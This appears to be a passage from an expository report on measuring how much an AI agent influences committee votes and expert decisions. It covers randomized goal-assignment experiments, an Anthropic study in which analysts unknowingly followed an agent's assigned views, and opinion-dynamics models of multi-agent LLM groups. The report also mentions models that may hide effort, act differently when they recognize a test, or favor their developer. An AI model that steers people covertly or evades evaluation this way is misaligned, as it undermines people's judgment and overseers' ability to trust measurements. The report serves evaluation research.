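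Kóczy (2006), in *Strategic power indices*, runs into the same difficulty with a different kind of strategy. His members try to increase their share of the Banzhaf index by refusing to join certain coalitions. Four parties have 3, 3, 2 and 2 votes, and six votes are enough to win. If a party with 2 votes refuses to join both larger parties when they could win without it, its share rises from 1/6 to 1/5, but only because the larger parties are decisive less often. The party itself is decisive no more often than before. Kóczy shows that an equilibrium always exists, but the parties can also reach one by blocking every winning coalition. To single out one result, he needs further assumptions about how willing the parties are to cooperate.

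### Agents that do not play an equilibrium

Equilibrium analysis assumes that a language model has a stable goal, predicts what the other members will do, and chooses the best response. Any of these assumptions may be false for the model, and for the human members too.

Some mistakes hardly affect the calculation. In the game with the veto, suppose the person knows that L is 0.3 and that the AI votes by tossing a coin one time in ten. The person's best proposal is still 0.6, which now passes 95 percent of the time. The average outcome falls from 0.6 to 0.57, and the AI's sensitivity falls from 2 to 1.9.

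Failing to look ahead can matter much more. Suppose the setter in the five-voter example always proposes its own ideal point without checking whether it can pass. It still gets its ideal policy 62.5 percent of the time, but in the remaining cases the voters reject the proposal and the policy stays at 0. The average outcome drops from 0.39 to 0.24. The voters now decide whether the setter gets its ideal policy or no change at all, rather than shifting the proposal a little in their direction.

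Napel and Widgrén's framework allows for such agents. An evaluator can replace equilibrium behavior with a rule of thumb, or assign probabilities directly to the actions, and then calculate how the outcome changes when the agent acts differently. The rule-based measures are a special case in which a coin toss decides every action. For an AI member, the evaluator could get better probabilities by offering the system a range of proposals and recording which ones it accepts. The equilibrium calculation could still be used to estimate what a more capable model could do in the same position, if the evaluator has the order of moves and the other members' goals right.

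## Testing influence by assigning the agent a goal

The accuracy of equilibrium calculations depends on their assumptions about how committee members behave. An evaluator who can run the AI system can avoid most of those assumptions by giving the agent a goal and observing what the committee decides. The basic experiment has five steps.

1. Choose a decision with two possible outcomes, A and B, that sensible members could each support.
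2. Before each session, toss a coin to decide whether the agent's private instructions tell it to work for A or for B.
3. Hide the result of the toss from the other members.
4. Run the whole process, including any drafting and discussion in which the agent would normally take part.
5. After many sessions, compare how often A happened under each goal.

$$\text{influence} = P(A \mid \text{goal } A) - P(A \mid \text{goal } B)$$

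The result is 1 if the outcome always follows the assigned goal, 0 if the goal makes no difference on average, and negative if the agent's efforts make the goal less likely to be met. It measures how sensitive the outcome is to the agent's goal, using observation instead of calculation.

Choosing the agent's goal by coin toss keeps luck from being counted as influence. The agent is equally likely to be for or against whatever the others already prefer, so agreement that would have happened anyway cancels out of the difference.

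Step 3 prevents the members from adjusting to the goal in advance, the way the eight people adjusted to the model that opposed spending. To measure that adjustment, the evaluator can run a second set of sessions in which the members learn the goal.

The main practical difficulty is that a precise estimate takes many sessions. In the earlier example with 200 trial sessions, the estimate was 22 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 8 to 36. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side of the estimate could take about 770 sessions for each goal. Running that many is cheap if every member is an AI system but very expensive if eight are people. People also can't decide the same motion afresh after they have already considered it.

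The agent may also ignore its instructions. If it pursued its goal in only 80 percent of the sessions where it was assigned one, and otherwise behaved as if it had none, its influence when it did try would be 0.22/0.8, or about 0.28. Both figures are useful, but only 0.22 comes directly from the coin toss.

An average can also hide influence. Suppose the agent's arguments persuade one kind of committee but turn another kind against its goal to the same degree. The average difference is then zero, even though the agent changed decisions in both kinds. The evaluator can detect this only by choosing the kinds of committee in advance and measuring the difference for each kind separately.

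### Fifty analysts and a coding agent

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an experiment of this type on 27 October 2026. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) summarizes it, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) gives the full account. The researchers asked 50 people who practise causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what, to analyze data with an AI agent and make a recommendation. Each analyst made the decisions alone and the agent had no vote, so the experiment measured the agent's influence over one person at a time.

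The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a programming agent running the model Claude Opus 4.8. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether its advisory program made farms more productive, and whether to roll it out or discontinue it. Before making a recommendation, the analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and each decision, including the recommendation, a separate coin toss determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

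The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 percent of the method decisions. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50 percent. To turn the rate into a difference, let a be the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent favors A, and b the share who choose B when it favors B. Then

$$P(A \mid \text{favors } A) - P(A \mid \text{favors } B) = a - (1-b) = a + b - 1$$

If the average of a and b is 0.86, the difference is 0.72, which matches the 72 percentage points that Herdagdelen and colleagues report. This is again Penrose's correction for luck (twice the success rate minus one), which is safe here because the experimenters actually tossed the coins.

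The pairs of options appear in the study's design diagram, reproduced in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026). The rates for each decision come from the news site Obozrevatel (*ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*), and the last column applies the formula to those rates.

| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% | 0.84 |
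| Weighting | By production, or equally for each farm | 90% | 0.80 |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels, or changes over time compared between groups | 82% | 0.64 |
| Farms covered | The full membership, or only enrolled farms | 81% | 0.62 |

With 50 analysts, each of these percentages is uncertain by roughly 8 to 11 points either way, so their order could easily be due to chance. The overall difference of 0.72 is much less likely to be due to chance. If the 200 decisions were independent, its 95 percent interval would run from 0.62 to 0.82. But one analyst's four decisions may well be correlated. In the extreme case, where each analyst either always followed the agent or never did, there would be only 50 independent observations and the interval would run from 0.53 to 0.91, which is still far above zero.

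On 77 percent of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analysts had taken a position, according to KIberblick, and on 39 percent the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* also reports that analysts who had already stated a preference dropped it in 60 percent of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6 percent when it agreed with them. The paper's estimate of the difference is 53 points. But if the agent spoke first on 77 percent of 200 decisions, analysts stated a preference first on at most about 46, and the agent would have disagreed with them on roughly half of those. With so few cases, the 60 percent could plausibly be anything from 40 to 80.

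#### The final recommendation

The agent's side in the last coin toss had a much smaller effect on the recommendation itself. When the agent favored rolling out the program, 54 percent of analysts recommended that, compared with 36 percent when it favored the alternative. With about 25 analysts in each group, the 95 percent interval for this 18-point difference is about −9 to 45 points. In the registered analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate a difference of 17 points, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no effect) of 0.069. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that the test was only for an effect in the agent's direction, and that a simpler, unadjusted analysis gave a p-value of 0.037. Testing for effects in both directions would roughly double both p-values. The data are compatible with no direct influence on the recommendation or a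 large one.

Part of the explanation may be that analysts already had an estimate by then, which they could check against the cooperative's threshold of a 3 to 4 percent gain in productivity. The study also tested whether the agent's side made people more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support. The estimated increase was 23 points, but with a p-value of 0.110, it too could be due to chance.

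Those estimates depended on the four method decisions, where the agent had far more influence. In an exploratory analysis, a rule using only the agent's assigned sides on those four decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61 percent of the time. Roll-out made up 61 percent of those recommendations but only about 45 percent of all recommendations, so roughly a quarter of the analysts must have recommended something else, leaving about 37 people. A prediction rule can fit a sample that small partly by chance.

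Still, the direct effect of 17 points probably understates what an agent with a single goal could do. The experimenters tossed a separate coin for each decision, so an agent often pushed the estimate up with one choice and down with another. An agent with the goal of keeping the program going could favor whichever option raised the estimate each time and let the analyst draw the conclusion. If one option in each pair helped the case for roll-out, all five coin tosses would select the helpful option for only one analyst in 32. Someone evaluating an agent's influence on a committee should therefore assign the agent one goal for the whole process, from the first draft to the final vote.

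#### Whether the analysts noticed

None of the analysts guessed that the agent's views had been chosen at random. Afterwards they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Those who always sided with the agent were as confident as the rest. According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced people who felt the recommendation was theirs about as much as it influenced those who said the agent had led.

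An evaluator therefore can't rely on asking committee members how much the AI member influenced them. Someone who finds an argument convincing may reasonably treat it as their own, so an inaccurate account isn't necessarily dishonest. TecnoAndroid makes a similar point about the main result, that following a sound argument for a defensible option isn't giving up one's judgment. The experiment can't show which analysts were persuaded and which just went along. It also doesn't separate the effect of the agent's arguments from the effect of its practical work. An agent that writes the code for its preferred option first makes that option easier to accept, whatever it argues. A follow-up could use one coin toss to choose the option the agent argues for and another to choose the option it codes first.

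#### How far the result applies elsewhere

The experimenters deliberately gave the agent stronger views than it might otherwise express, and they warn that its influence may be smaller in ordinary work. They studied one task with synthetic data, one profession and one model. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

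Experience may affect how much an AI influences people. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI investment advice, the 152 participants who called themselves beginners or intermediate investors moved further toward the AI's advice than the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. The comparison was exploratory and relied on self-rated expertise, but it is still a good reason to test a system with people who resemble the real members.

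One of Anthropic's checks suggests that an agent's ordinary views are also a cause for concern. With no assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Suppose two research teams use such agents, both agents favor the same options, and each team follows its agent 86 percent of the time. The teams would agree on any one decision 76 percent of the time and on all four method decisions 33 percent of the time. If they chose by coin toss, they would agree on all four 6 percent of the time. An agent with its ordinary views might well persuade less often than one assigned a side, but a reader who took the teams' agreement as independent confirmation could still be badly misled.

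### Comparing the agent with something else

Besides assigning the agent opposite goals, an evaluator can remove it, replace it with another agent, or change one thing it says. The committee of nine shows how much the measured influence depends on which comparison the evaluator chooses. Suppose the eight people vote by coin toss, the AI member does nothing but vote, and a motion needs five yes votes even if a seat is empty.

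| Comparison | Change in the chance that the motion passes |
|---|---|
| AI told to pass the motion, against AI told to defeat it | 0.273 |
| AI told to pass the motion, against an empty seat | 0.273 |
| AI told to defeat the motion, against an empty seat | 0 |
| AI told to pass the motion, against a person who votes by coin toss | 0.137 |
| AI told to defeat the motion, against the same person | −0.137 |

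An empty seat has the same effect as a no vote, so removing an AI member that opposes everything would change nothing. An evaluator might then wrongly conclude that its seat was harmless. Removal is the right comparison for a board deciding whether to have an AI member, because it shows what the board would decide without one. Removal measures the combined effect of what this agent wants and what the seat allows it to do.

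Removing an adviser also removes the help it gives, whichever outcome it favors. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, with 3,132 participants in all, who answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Some received deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. They said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI, were about a third as accurate, and were nearly twice as confident. This comparison shows the effect of bad advice relative to no advice, but not how far the answers would have moved if the AI had suggested something else.

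Whether the agent is removed also needs to be decided at random. In Anthropic's study, another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used it, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. But the 11 were self-selected and had less experience on average, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to the agent.

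Replacing the agent with a baseline, such as a person, an older model or a simple rule, measures how much it matters which agent holds the seat. A model that behaves exactly like its replacement will score zero, however much influence the seat carries. The comparison would therefore help a company deciding whether to upgrade, but not a regulator deciding how many votes to allow.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* studied negotiation instead of voting. Claude agents interviewed volunteers about what they wanted and how they liked to bargain, then bought and sold real goods for them with a budget of 100 dollars each. The organizers ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used the same model, and in the other two, the organizers randomly assigned each person one of two models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger model got better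 deals, and the people with the weaker one didn't notice. The agents' goals came from the volunteers' instructions, so it makes sense to measure success directly.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This is strong evidence that an AI agent could be the most persuasive member of a group, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that its arguments carry only as much weight as a human colleague's. But a ratio of three doesn't give the size of the change in any one decision, since it could mean an increase from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent.

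### Changing one action or message

The narrowest experiment changes a single thing the agent does and leaves the rest alone. Jaques and colleagues (2019) built a measure on this idea in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with artificial agents that learn to play simple games by trial and error. When agent k takes an action, the method finds the probability of each move that agent j might make next. It then works out what those probabilities would have been for every other action k could have taken, and averages them according to how likely k was to take each one. The influence of the action is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

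$$D_{\text{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s)\,p(\tilde a_k \mid s)\right]$$

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average divergence over k's actions is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, the kind of quantity that empowerment maximizes.

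Jaques and colleagues set out to train agents rather than audit them. They rewarded agents for influencing others and found that this improved cooperation in games where each player gains by leaving the work to the rest. One agent learned to move only when there were apples to collect, so another agent could infer from its movement that apples were nearby. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, which Wang and colleagues published in 2020, extends the idea beyond the other agent's next move to include what happens to that agent and the rewards it can expect.

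The measure doesn't require knowing the agent's goal, but it has two drawbacks for evaluating committees. First, it measures influence on each colleague's action rather than on the committee's decision. Suppose the AI member is equally likely to argue for or against a motion, and each colleague votes the way the AI argues 55 percent of the time. The measure puts the AI's influence on each colleague at only about 0.007 bits, but a shift of this size across eight people has a large effect on the outcome.

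The second drawback is redundancy. If the agent makes the same argument in three messages, deleting any one may change nothing because the other two are enough. An evaluator who tested the messages one at a time would then conclude that none of them mattered. There is also no complete list of the messages a language model could have sent, so the evaluator has to choose a substitute and rerun the discussion from that point. Testing individual messages works well for finding out whether a particular claim changed a particular decision, but poorly for estimating the agent's total influence.

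### Separating the vote from the arguments

An agent pursues an assigned goal through both its vote and its persuasion, so the basic experiment measures their combined effect. Two coin tosses can separate them. The first decides whether the agent argues for or against the motion. After the discussion, the second decides whether the organizers enter a yes or a no vote in its name. The agent shouldn't know about the second toss, since it might argue differently if it thought its own vote didn't count. Voting also has to be secret and simultaneous, or the entered vote might sway other voters.

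In the committee of nine, the agent's vote alone has an influence of 0.273. Suppose the agent's arguments also sway its colleagues, so that each votes yes with probability 0.55 if the agent argued for the motion and 0.45 if it argued against. The colleagues still vote independently of one another.

An agent that wants the motion to pass argues for it and votes yes. At least four of the eight people must then vote yes:

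$$\sum_{k=4}^{8}\binom{8}{k}(0.55)^k(0.45)^{8-k} = 0.740$$

An agent that wants to defeat it argues against it and votes no, so the motion needs five of the eight:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}(0.45)^k(0.55)^{8-k} = 0.260$$

The difference, about 0.479, is the agent's total influence. The same calculation with the vote and the arguments supporting opposite sides gives the remaining pass rates in the table.

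| | Yes vote entered | No vote entered |
|---|---|---|
| Agent argues for the motion | 0.740 | 0.477 |
| Agent argues against the motion | 0.523 | 0.260 |

Within either row, the vote makes a difference of 0.263. That is slightly less than 0.273 because persuasion makes four-four splits rarer. Within either column, the arguments make a difference of 0.217. So arguments that move each person by 10 percentage points add nearly as much influence as a vote. The arguments would have the same effect if the agent had no vote and the motion still needed five of the eight people. SKAI would be in that position if the Kazakh regulator is right that SKAI's vote has no legal force.

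If the arguments moved each person from 40 to 60 percent instead, the total would be 0.653, with 0.232 from the vote and 0.420 from persuasion. If they were as effective as the agent's arguments in Anthropic's experiment, moving each person from 14 to 86 percent, the outcome would follow the agent's goal almost every time. There is no reason to expect such a strong effect in a real committee, where people hear opposing arguments and the AI doesn't work alone with each of them for an hour.

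It isn't enough to measure how far the agent moves each person separately. Suppose that in one meeting in ten the agent makes an argument so good that all eight people vote its way, and in the other nine nobody listens. Each person still votes its way 55 percent of the time, but the agent's total influence is now

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.273 = 0.346$$

This is well below 0.479, because an argument that persuades eight people at once mostly adds votes the motion doesn't need. Discussion among the colleagues could raise or lower the result, so the evaluator has to run the whole committee to measure its effect.

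### Influence among language models

When the other members are also language models, the evaluator can run thousands of sessions and can restart a discussion from the same point with one thing changed. The simplest design is an exchange of answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023), several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The method was meant to improve accuracy, but two such rounds can also measure influence if the evaluator controls what the models read.

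A model may change its answer between rounds even if no other model influenced it. Suppose 30 percent of models change their answer after reading their colleagues' answers, but 10 percent would have changed it if simply asked the same question again. Reading the answers then accounts for at most 20 percentage points, and even that may be the effect of the group as a whole. To isolate one agent's influence, the evaluator replaces its first-round answer with the opposite answer in randomly chosen runs, keeps the other answers the same, and compares the second round with and without the replacement. The difference in each colleague's answer measures the agent's influence over that colleague, and the difference in the group's final decision measures its influence over the outcome.

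Another approach is to test one model against scripted agents, much as the psychologist Solomon Asch tested people in the 1950s by surrounding them with actors who gave wrong answers. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) had language models answer reasoning problems after seeing other agents' answers, and varied the size of the majority and the length of the interaction. Models sometimes gave up correct answers to agree with the others. Because the other agents' behavior is fixed, this design isolates one model's response to pressure, but it can't show how far the pressure would spread through a group whose members all respond to one another.

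*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) examines that spread. Pairs of agents repeatedly tried to choose the same name for something, remembering only their own recent encounters, until the whole population settled on one name. The experimenters then added agents instructed to stick to a different name, which in effect assigned a goal to several seats at once. A large enough minority of these agents could make everyone else switch, and the size required varied widely between models. All these studies used models well behind those of late 2026, so their designs are more useful now than their exact rates.

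When members tend to follow the majority, the order of speaking can matter more than the vote. Suppose the committee of nine votes aloud, one member at a time. A fair coin toss decides the private view of each of the AI member's eight colleagues. Each colleague votes for that view unless one side is already ahead by two or more votes, in which case the colleague votes with the leading side.

If the AI member votes first and says yes, the second member agrees half the time. Yes is then two votes ahead, and everyone else follows. If the second member disagrees, the score is one all, and by symmetry the motion has an even chance. The probability that it passes is therefore

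$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

If the AI member opens with a no, the probability is 0.25, so its influence is 0.5, compared with 0.273 in a simultaneous vote. If it votes last, it can decide the result only when the first eight votes split evenly. For that to happen, the second member of each successive pair must disagree with the first, which has probability (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625. The agent therefore has eight times as much influence when it votes first as when it votes last. An experiment that always lets the agent vote first will overstate its influence in a body where its place in the voting order is random, so an evaluator should vary the order as well as the goal.

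Running such an experiment is more reliable than using old transcripts to estimate how much weight members give one another's opinions. But the results apply only to the models and instructions tested. Replacing one of the other members with a newer model could change how readily the group follows a majority.

### The agent's own goal

An experiment with assigned goals measures how well the agent can pursue those goals, but not what it would want without those instructions. A lawyer who wins most of her cases for both landlords and tenants is evidently persuasive, but her record doesn't show which side she prefers. Similarly, the difference of 0.72 in Anthropic's study isn't evidence that Claude prefers either yield per hectare or yield per dollar.

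The result also doesn't set an upper limit on the agent's influence. A model might work harder for a goal of its own than for an assigned one, or hide its effort better, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. A model might also refuse to pursue a goal that conflicts with its training, in which case the experiment would measure low influence even if the agent's role allowed a lot. Anthropic's experiment required the agent to be honest, so its result also excludes any influence the agent could have gained by deceiving people.

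The measured influence also depends on which goals are assigned. In the earlier example where last year's budget stayed in force after a rejection, the agent got the same budget whether it wanted 600,000 dollars or 900,000. An experiment that assigned only those two goals would find no influence, while one that assigned 400,000 and 500,000 would find that the agent got exactly the budget it wanted. An evaluator should therefore assign goals across the whole range, including some that no current member holds.

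Running the agent with no assigned goal shows what it tends to choose. But even if it makes the same choice in 91 percent of runs, the reason might be a habit from training, the wording of the task or a judgment about the evidence. None of these is necessarily a goal that the agent would pursue through other means.

Comparing a model with others on the same test can also make an apparent preference disappear. *Value leakage*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers whether a language model's values silently shape its answers. A commenter on the post examined Claude's estimates for several AI companies and found that Claude seemed to treat its developer, Anthropic, differently from the others. However, relative to each model's answers when the question named no company, Google's Gemini showed most of the same shift for Anthropic. The remaining difference between the two models was smaller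 than the variation among three wordings of the question. The commenter was also unsure whether any of the three models in the comparison could serve as a neutral reference.

A better test of a suspected goal would keep the task the same and vary only whether the outcome served that goal. For example, if an AI member might favor its developer's products, the evaluator could put the same contract before the committee many times, choosing the supplier's name at random each time. If the agent argued differently depending on the name, that would be evidence that it preferred one, provided the evaluator also ran other models to see whether they reacted the same way. The evaluator could then compare the committee's decisions to see whether the preference affected the outcome. However, this method tests only goals the evaluator has thought of.

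## Estimating influence from records of past decisions

An evaluator who can't run the agent, or who arrives after the decisions are over, has to work from the committee's records, which may include votes, drafts, messages, minutes and outcomes. The agent's positions in those decisions weren't randomly assigned, so anything that influenced the agent may have influenced its colleagues too.

Suppose the committee of nine has decided 50 motions. The AI member circulated a written opinion before each meeting, and the outcome matched that opinion 45 times. The AI may have persuaded people, but the matches could have other causes. The members all read the same papers, which may have pointed clearly one way on many motions. Some members may also have asked an AI assistant to summarize the papers. The summaries could have led them to the AI member's view even if the assistant was a different model,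 since models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Or the AI member may have predicted the majority from the committee's past decisions, in which case its opinion would often match the outcome even if nobody read it.

Which explanation is right affects what we should expect if a model with other views replaced the agent. Most decisions would stay the same if the papers produced the agreement, but the decisions would change if persuasion produced it.

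### The reflection problem

*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) examines when data on people's behavior can show that a group influences its members. A group's average behavior is calculated from its members' behavior, so the two move together whether or not anyone follows the group. Manski called this difficulty the reflection problem.

A simplified version of his model shows why. Let y be a member's support for a motion on a scale from 0 to 1, ȳ the average support of all nine members, and z the strength of the case in the papers they have all read. Then

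$$y = \beta\,\bar{y} + \gamma z$$

Here β measures how closely members follow the group, and γ how strongly they respond to the papers. Since everyone has read the same papers, everyone arrives at the same level of support:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\beta}\,z$$

The record shows how support rises with the strength of the case, which is enough to calculate γ/(1 − β) but not β itself. The committees in this table would leave identical records. The last column gives the rise in average support if the AI member's own support went from 0 to 1 for a reason unrelated to the papers.

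| β (follows the group) | γ (responds to the papers) | Average support when z = 0.6 | Rise in the average caused by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

The AI member has more than three times as much influence in the last committee as in the first, and a thousand more motions of the same kind would not show which committee it sits on.

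The evaluator may also not know whom each member listens to. Manski proves that a researcher who doesn't know this can't infer it from behavior alone. A director who usually ends up agreeing with the AI may be following the AI, the chair, or a colleague who follows the AI. Manski also criticizes researchers for never asking whether people observe the group they supposedly imitate. When one member is an AI, an evaluator can often check whether the others saw its opinion. If the system logs who opened that opinion, and a director voted the AI's way without opening it, the document probably didn't persuade the director directly.

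The order of events is limited evidence of influence. Manski accepts that a time lag can separate influence from coincidence, but only if influence works with that lag and behavior has not yet settled. Minutes record who spoke first, which is more information than most of the studies he reviewed had, but not when each director decided or what directors said to each other outside the meeting.

Manski concluded that observed behavior isn't enough and has to be supplemented with experiments and people's own accounts. Those accounts seem unreliable here, since few of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

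### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

A discussion that lasts several rounds contains more information than a single vote, because opinions change along the way. The usual model of such changes is one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each member starts with an initial opinion, which is a number such as the probability that a motion is a good idea. In every later round, the member takes a weighted average of the others' latest opinions and mixes it with its own initial opinion:

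$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-s_i)\,x_i(0)$$

The listening weight w_ij is the attention member i gives to member j, and each member's weights add up to 1. The susceptibility s_i is how much member i lets the others' views count, and 1 − s_i is the member's stubbornness.

An example group has one AI system and two people, and each member listens equally to the other two. The AI gives a weight of 0.2 to the others' views and 0.8 to its own initial view. Each person gives 0.8 to the others' views and 0.2 to their own initial view. The AI's initial view is 1, and both people's initial views are 0.

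| Round | AI | Each person | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.480 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.544 | 0.661 |
| Final | 0.923 | 0.615 | 0.718 |

The final row shows the opinions once they stop changing. If a is the AI's opinion and p is each person's, then a = 0.8 + 0.2p and p = 0.4a + 0.4p, so a = 0.923 and p = 0.615.

Because every step is a weighted average, the final group average is also a weighted average of the initial opinions. The AI has a weight of 0.718, and each of the two people has a weight of 0.141. These weights don't depend on the members' initial opinions, so the evaluator doesn't need to know what the AI wants. If all three members were equally stubborn, each would have a weight of one third. The AI's extra weight therefore comes entirely from its greater stubbornness and requires no skill at arguing.

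In the committee of nine, the same degrees of stubbornness would give the AI a weight of 0.349 in the average opinion, about three times an equal share, but this extra weight need not change which votes it decides. Suppose everyone starts at either 0 or 1, and after the discussion each member votes yes if their opinion is above 0.5. If the eight people start out split four to four, they all end up on the AI's side, and the vote is nine to nothing. With any other split, the people's initial majority still wins. The AI therefore decides the same motions as it would if the committee voted without discussion. However, after discussion those motions appear in the minutes as unanimous, so an evaluator who searched for close votes would examine the wrong ones.

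### Fitting the model to real discussions

To apply the model to records, the evaluator looks for the listening weights and stubbornness that best reproduce the opinions in each round. In a group of five whose members can also give weight to their own latest opinions, each member has four free listening weights and one stubbornness value to estimate. Each round of a yes-or-no discussion supplies only one equation per member, and rounds after the opinions have settled add almost no information.

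*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to groups of five copies of a language model. The copies started with different stances on a fictional person called Noah, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and discussed him for 20 rounds. A separate program scored the tone of every message. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, so all the language models were more like the two people in the example than like the AI. The fitted model described DeepSeek V3's discussions well and Mistral Large's poorly, so the figure of 0.98 is the least trustworthy. Each copy's initial opinion also stayed in its instructions throughout, which may explain some of the stubbornness.

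Scoring messages adds another source of error. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested its method by setting each agent's stubbornness in advance, and recovered it from the dialogue. But the models distorted the opinions they passed on: GPT models exaggerated in both directions, Llama shifted everything downward, and Claude amplified negative opinions. An evaluator who compared a Claude agent with a GPT agent on tone alone could therefore mistake a difference in how the models express opinions for a change in opinion.

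*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which five agents discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds and each could read what all the others wrote. The experimenters used three models and 700 questions, and told the agents to act in different roles, such as a doctor or a careless student. The fitted model reproduced the agents' beliefs closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.002. The groups usually reached a consensus, and one or two agents tended to dominate it.

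The dominant agent changed from question to question. A program given the agents' initial beliefs and instructions, among other features, could identify the most influential one with an accuracy of 0.9. An agent's confidence was among the best predictors, especially relative to that of the next most confident agent. Bause and colleagues also found that stubborn agents were the most influential, but the formula itself partly produces that result, as the three-member example shows. The finding about confidence is more informative because they measured confidence before the discussion.

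A weight estimated from last year's motions may therefore not apply to the next one. An AI member could have little weight on routine matters and a great deal on the few questions where it sounds more confident than everyone else. Bause and colleagues warn that a group can trust an overconfident member too much, and that agreement may reflect a shared bias instead of independent confirmation.

#### Opinions that leave the starting range

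In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, opinions always stay between the lowest and highest initial opinions. Real groups move outside this range for good reasons. If three members have independent evidence that each makes them 60 percent sure, they should be about 77 percent sure after pooling it. The model would keep them at 60 percent, whatever listening weights it used.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, studied 90 discussions in which three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. At least one agent's confidence in the right answer rose more than 10 points above every agent's starting value in 77 percent of discussions with Llama 3.1, and in about a quarter with two other models. In one discussion, confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

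They explain this by giving each agent a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps pulling it regardless of what the others say. They estimated the anchors from two discussions of a case and used them to predict the round-by-round changes in a third. For Llama, the predictions accounted for 44 percent of the variation, compared with 4 percent for the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model. For the other two language models, the anchors gave no improvement on average, and for one of them they made the predictions much worse. The ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model never accounted for more than 12 percent. That is much worse than Bause and colleagues' close fit, perhaps because predicting changes in a new discussion is harder than reproducing the beliefs in an old one.

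A hidden anchor should not be read as the agent's real goal. Pokharel and Dantu caution against treating it even as an internal belief, since they infer it from the agent's stated probabilities and never look inside the model. The estimates are also weak. With only five rounds per discussion, between 46 and 87 percent of the individual estimates were compatible with no anchor. An agent that drifts toward one answer may also just be thinking about the symptoms for longer.

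### Which model moves the consensus

The groups so far consisted of copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models of different strength, such as Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in groups of 24. The labels were meaningless five-letter strings, and each agent remembered the last 20 it had heard. At the start, every agent's memory contained only its own model's label. In each step, one randomly chosen agent said a label to another, which added it to its memory. The experimenters recorded which label the whole group eventually adopted.

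In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often over 108 trials. With two models and 12 agents each, the larger model won between 67 and 83 percent of the time in the four families tested. Three models of similar size from different families won 39, 36 and 25 percent of trials, which is not clearly different from chance. Each model may still have influenced the result, because win rates show only whether one model had more influence than another.

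Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models more consistently repeat the most common label in their memory, so their label survives long enough to spread. The instructions didn't ask the agents to agree or give them a reason to want their own label to win. A model can therefore steer a group without pursuing any goal, so finding that an AI member moves the consensus isn't evidence that it has an agenda.

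The random pairing rules out the possibility that the stronger model won because of a better place in the conversation. But exchanging single nonsense words is very different from arguing about a budget. Minegishi and colleagues did not test free discussion, questions with a right answer, or groups in which some members talk to each other more than others do.

### Persuasion, compliance and winning at Werewolf

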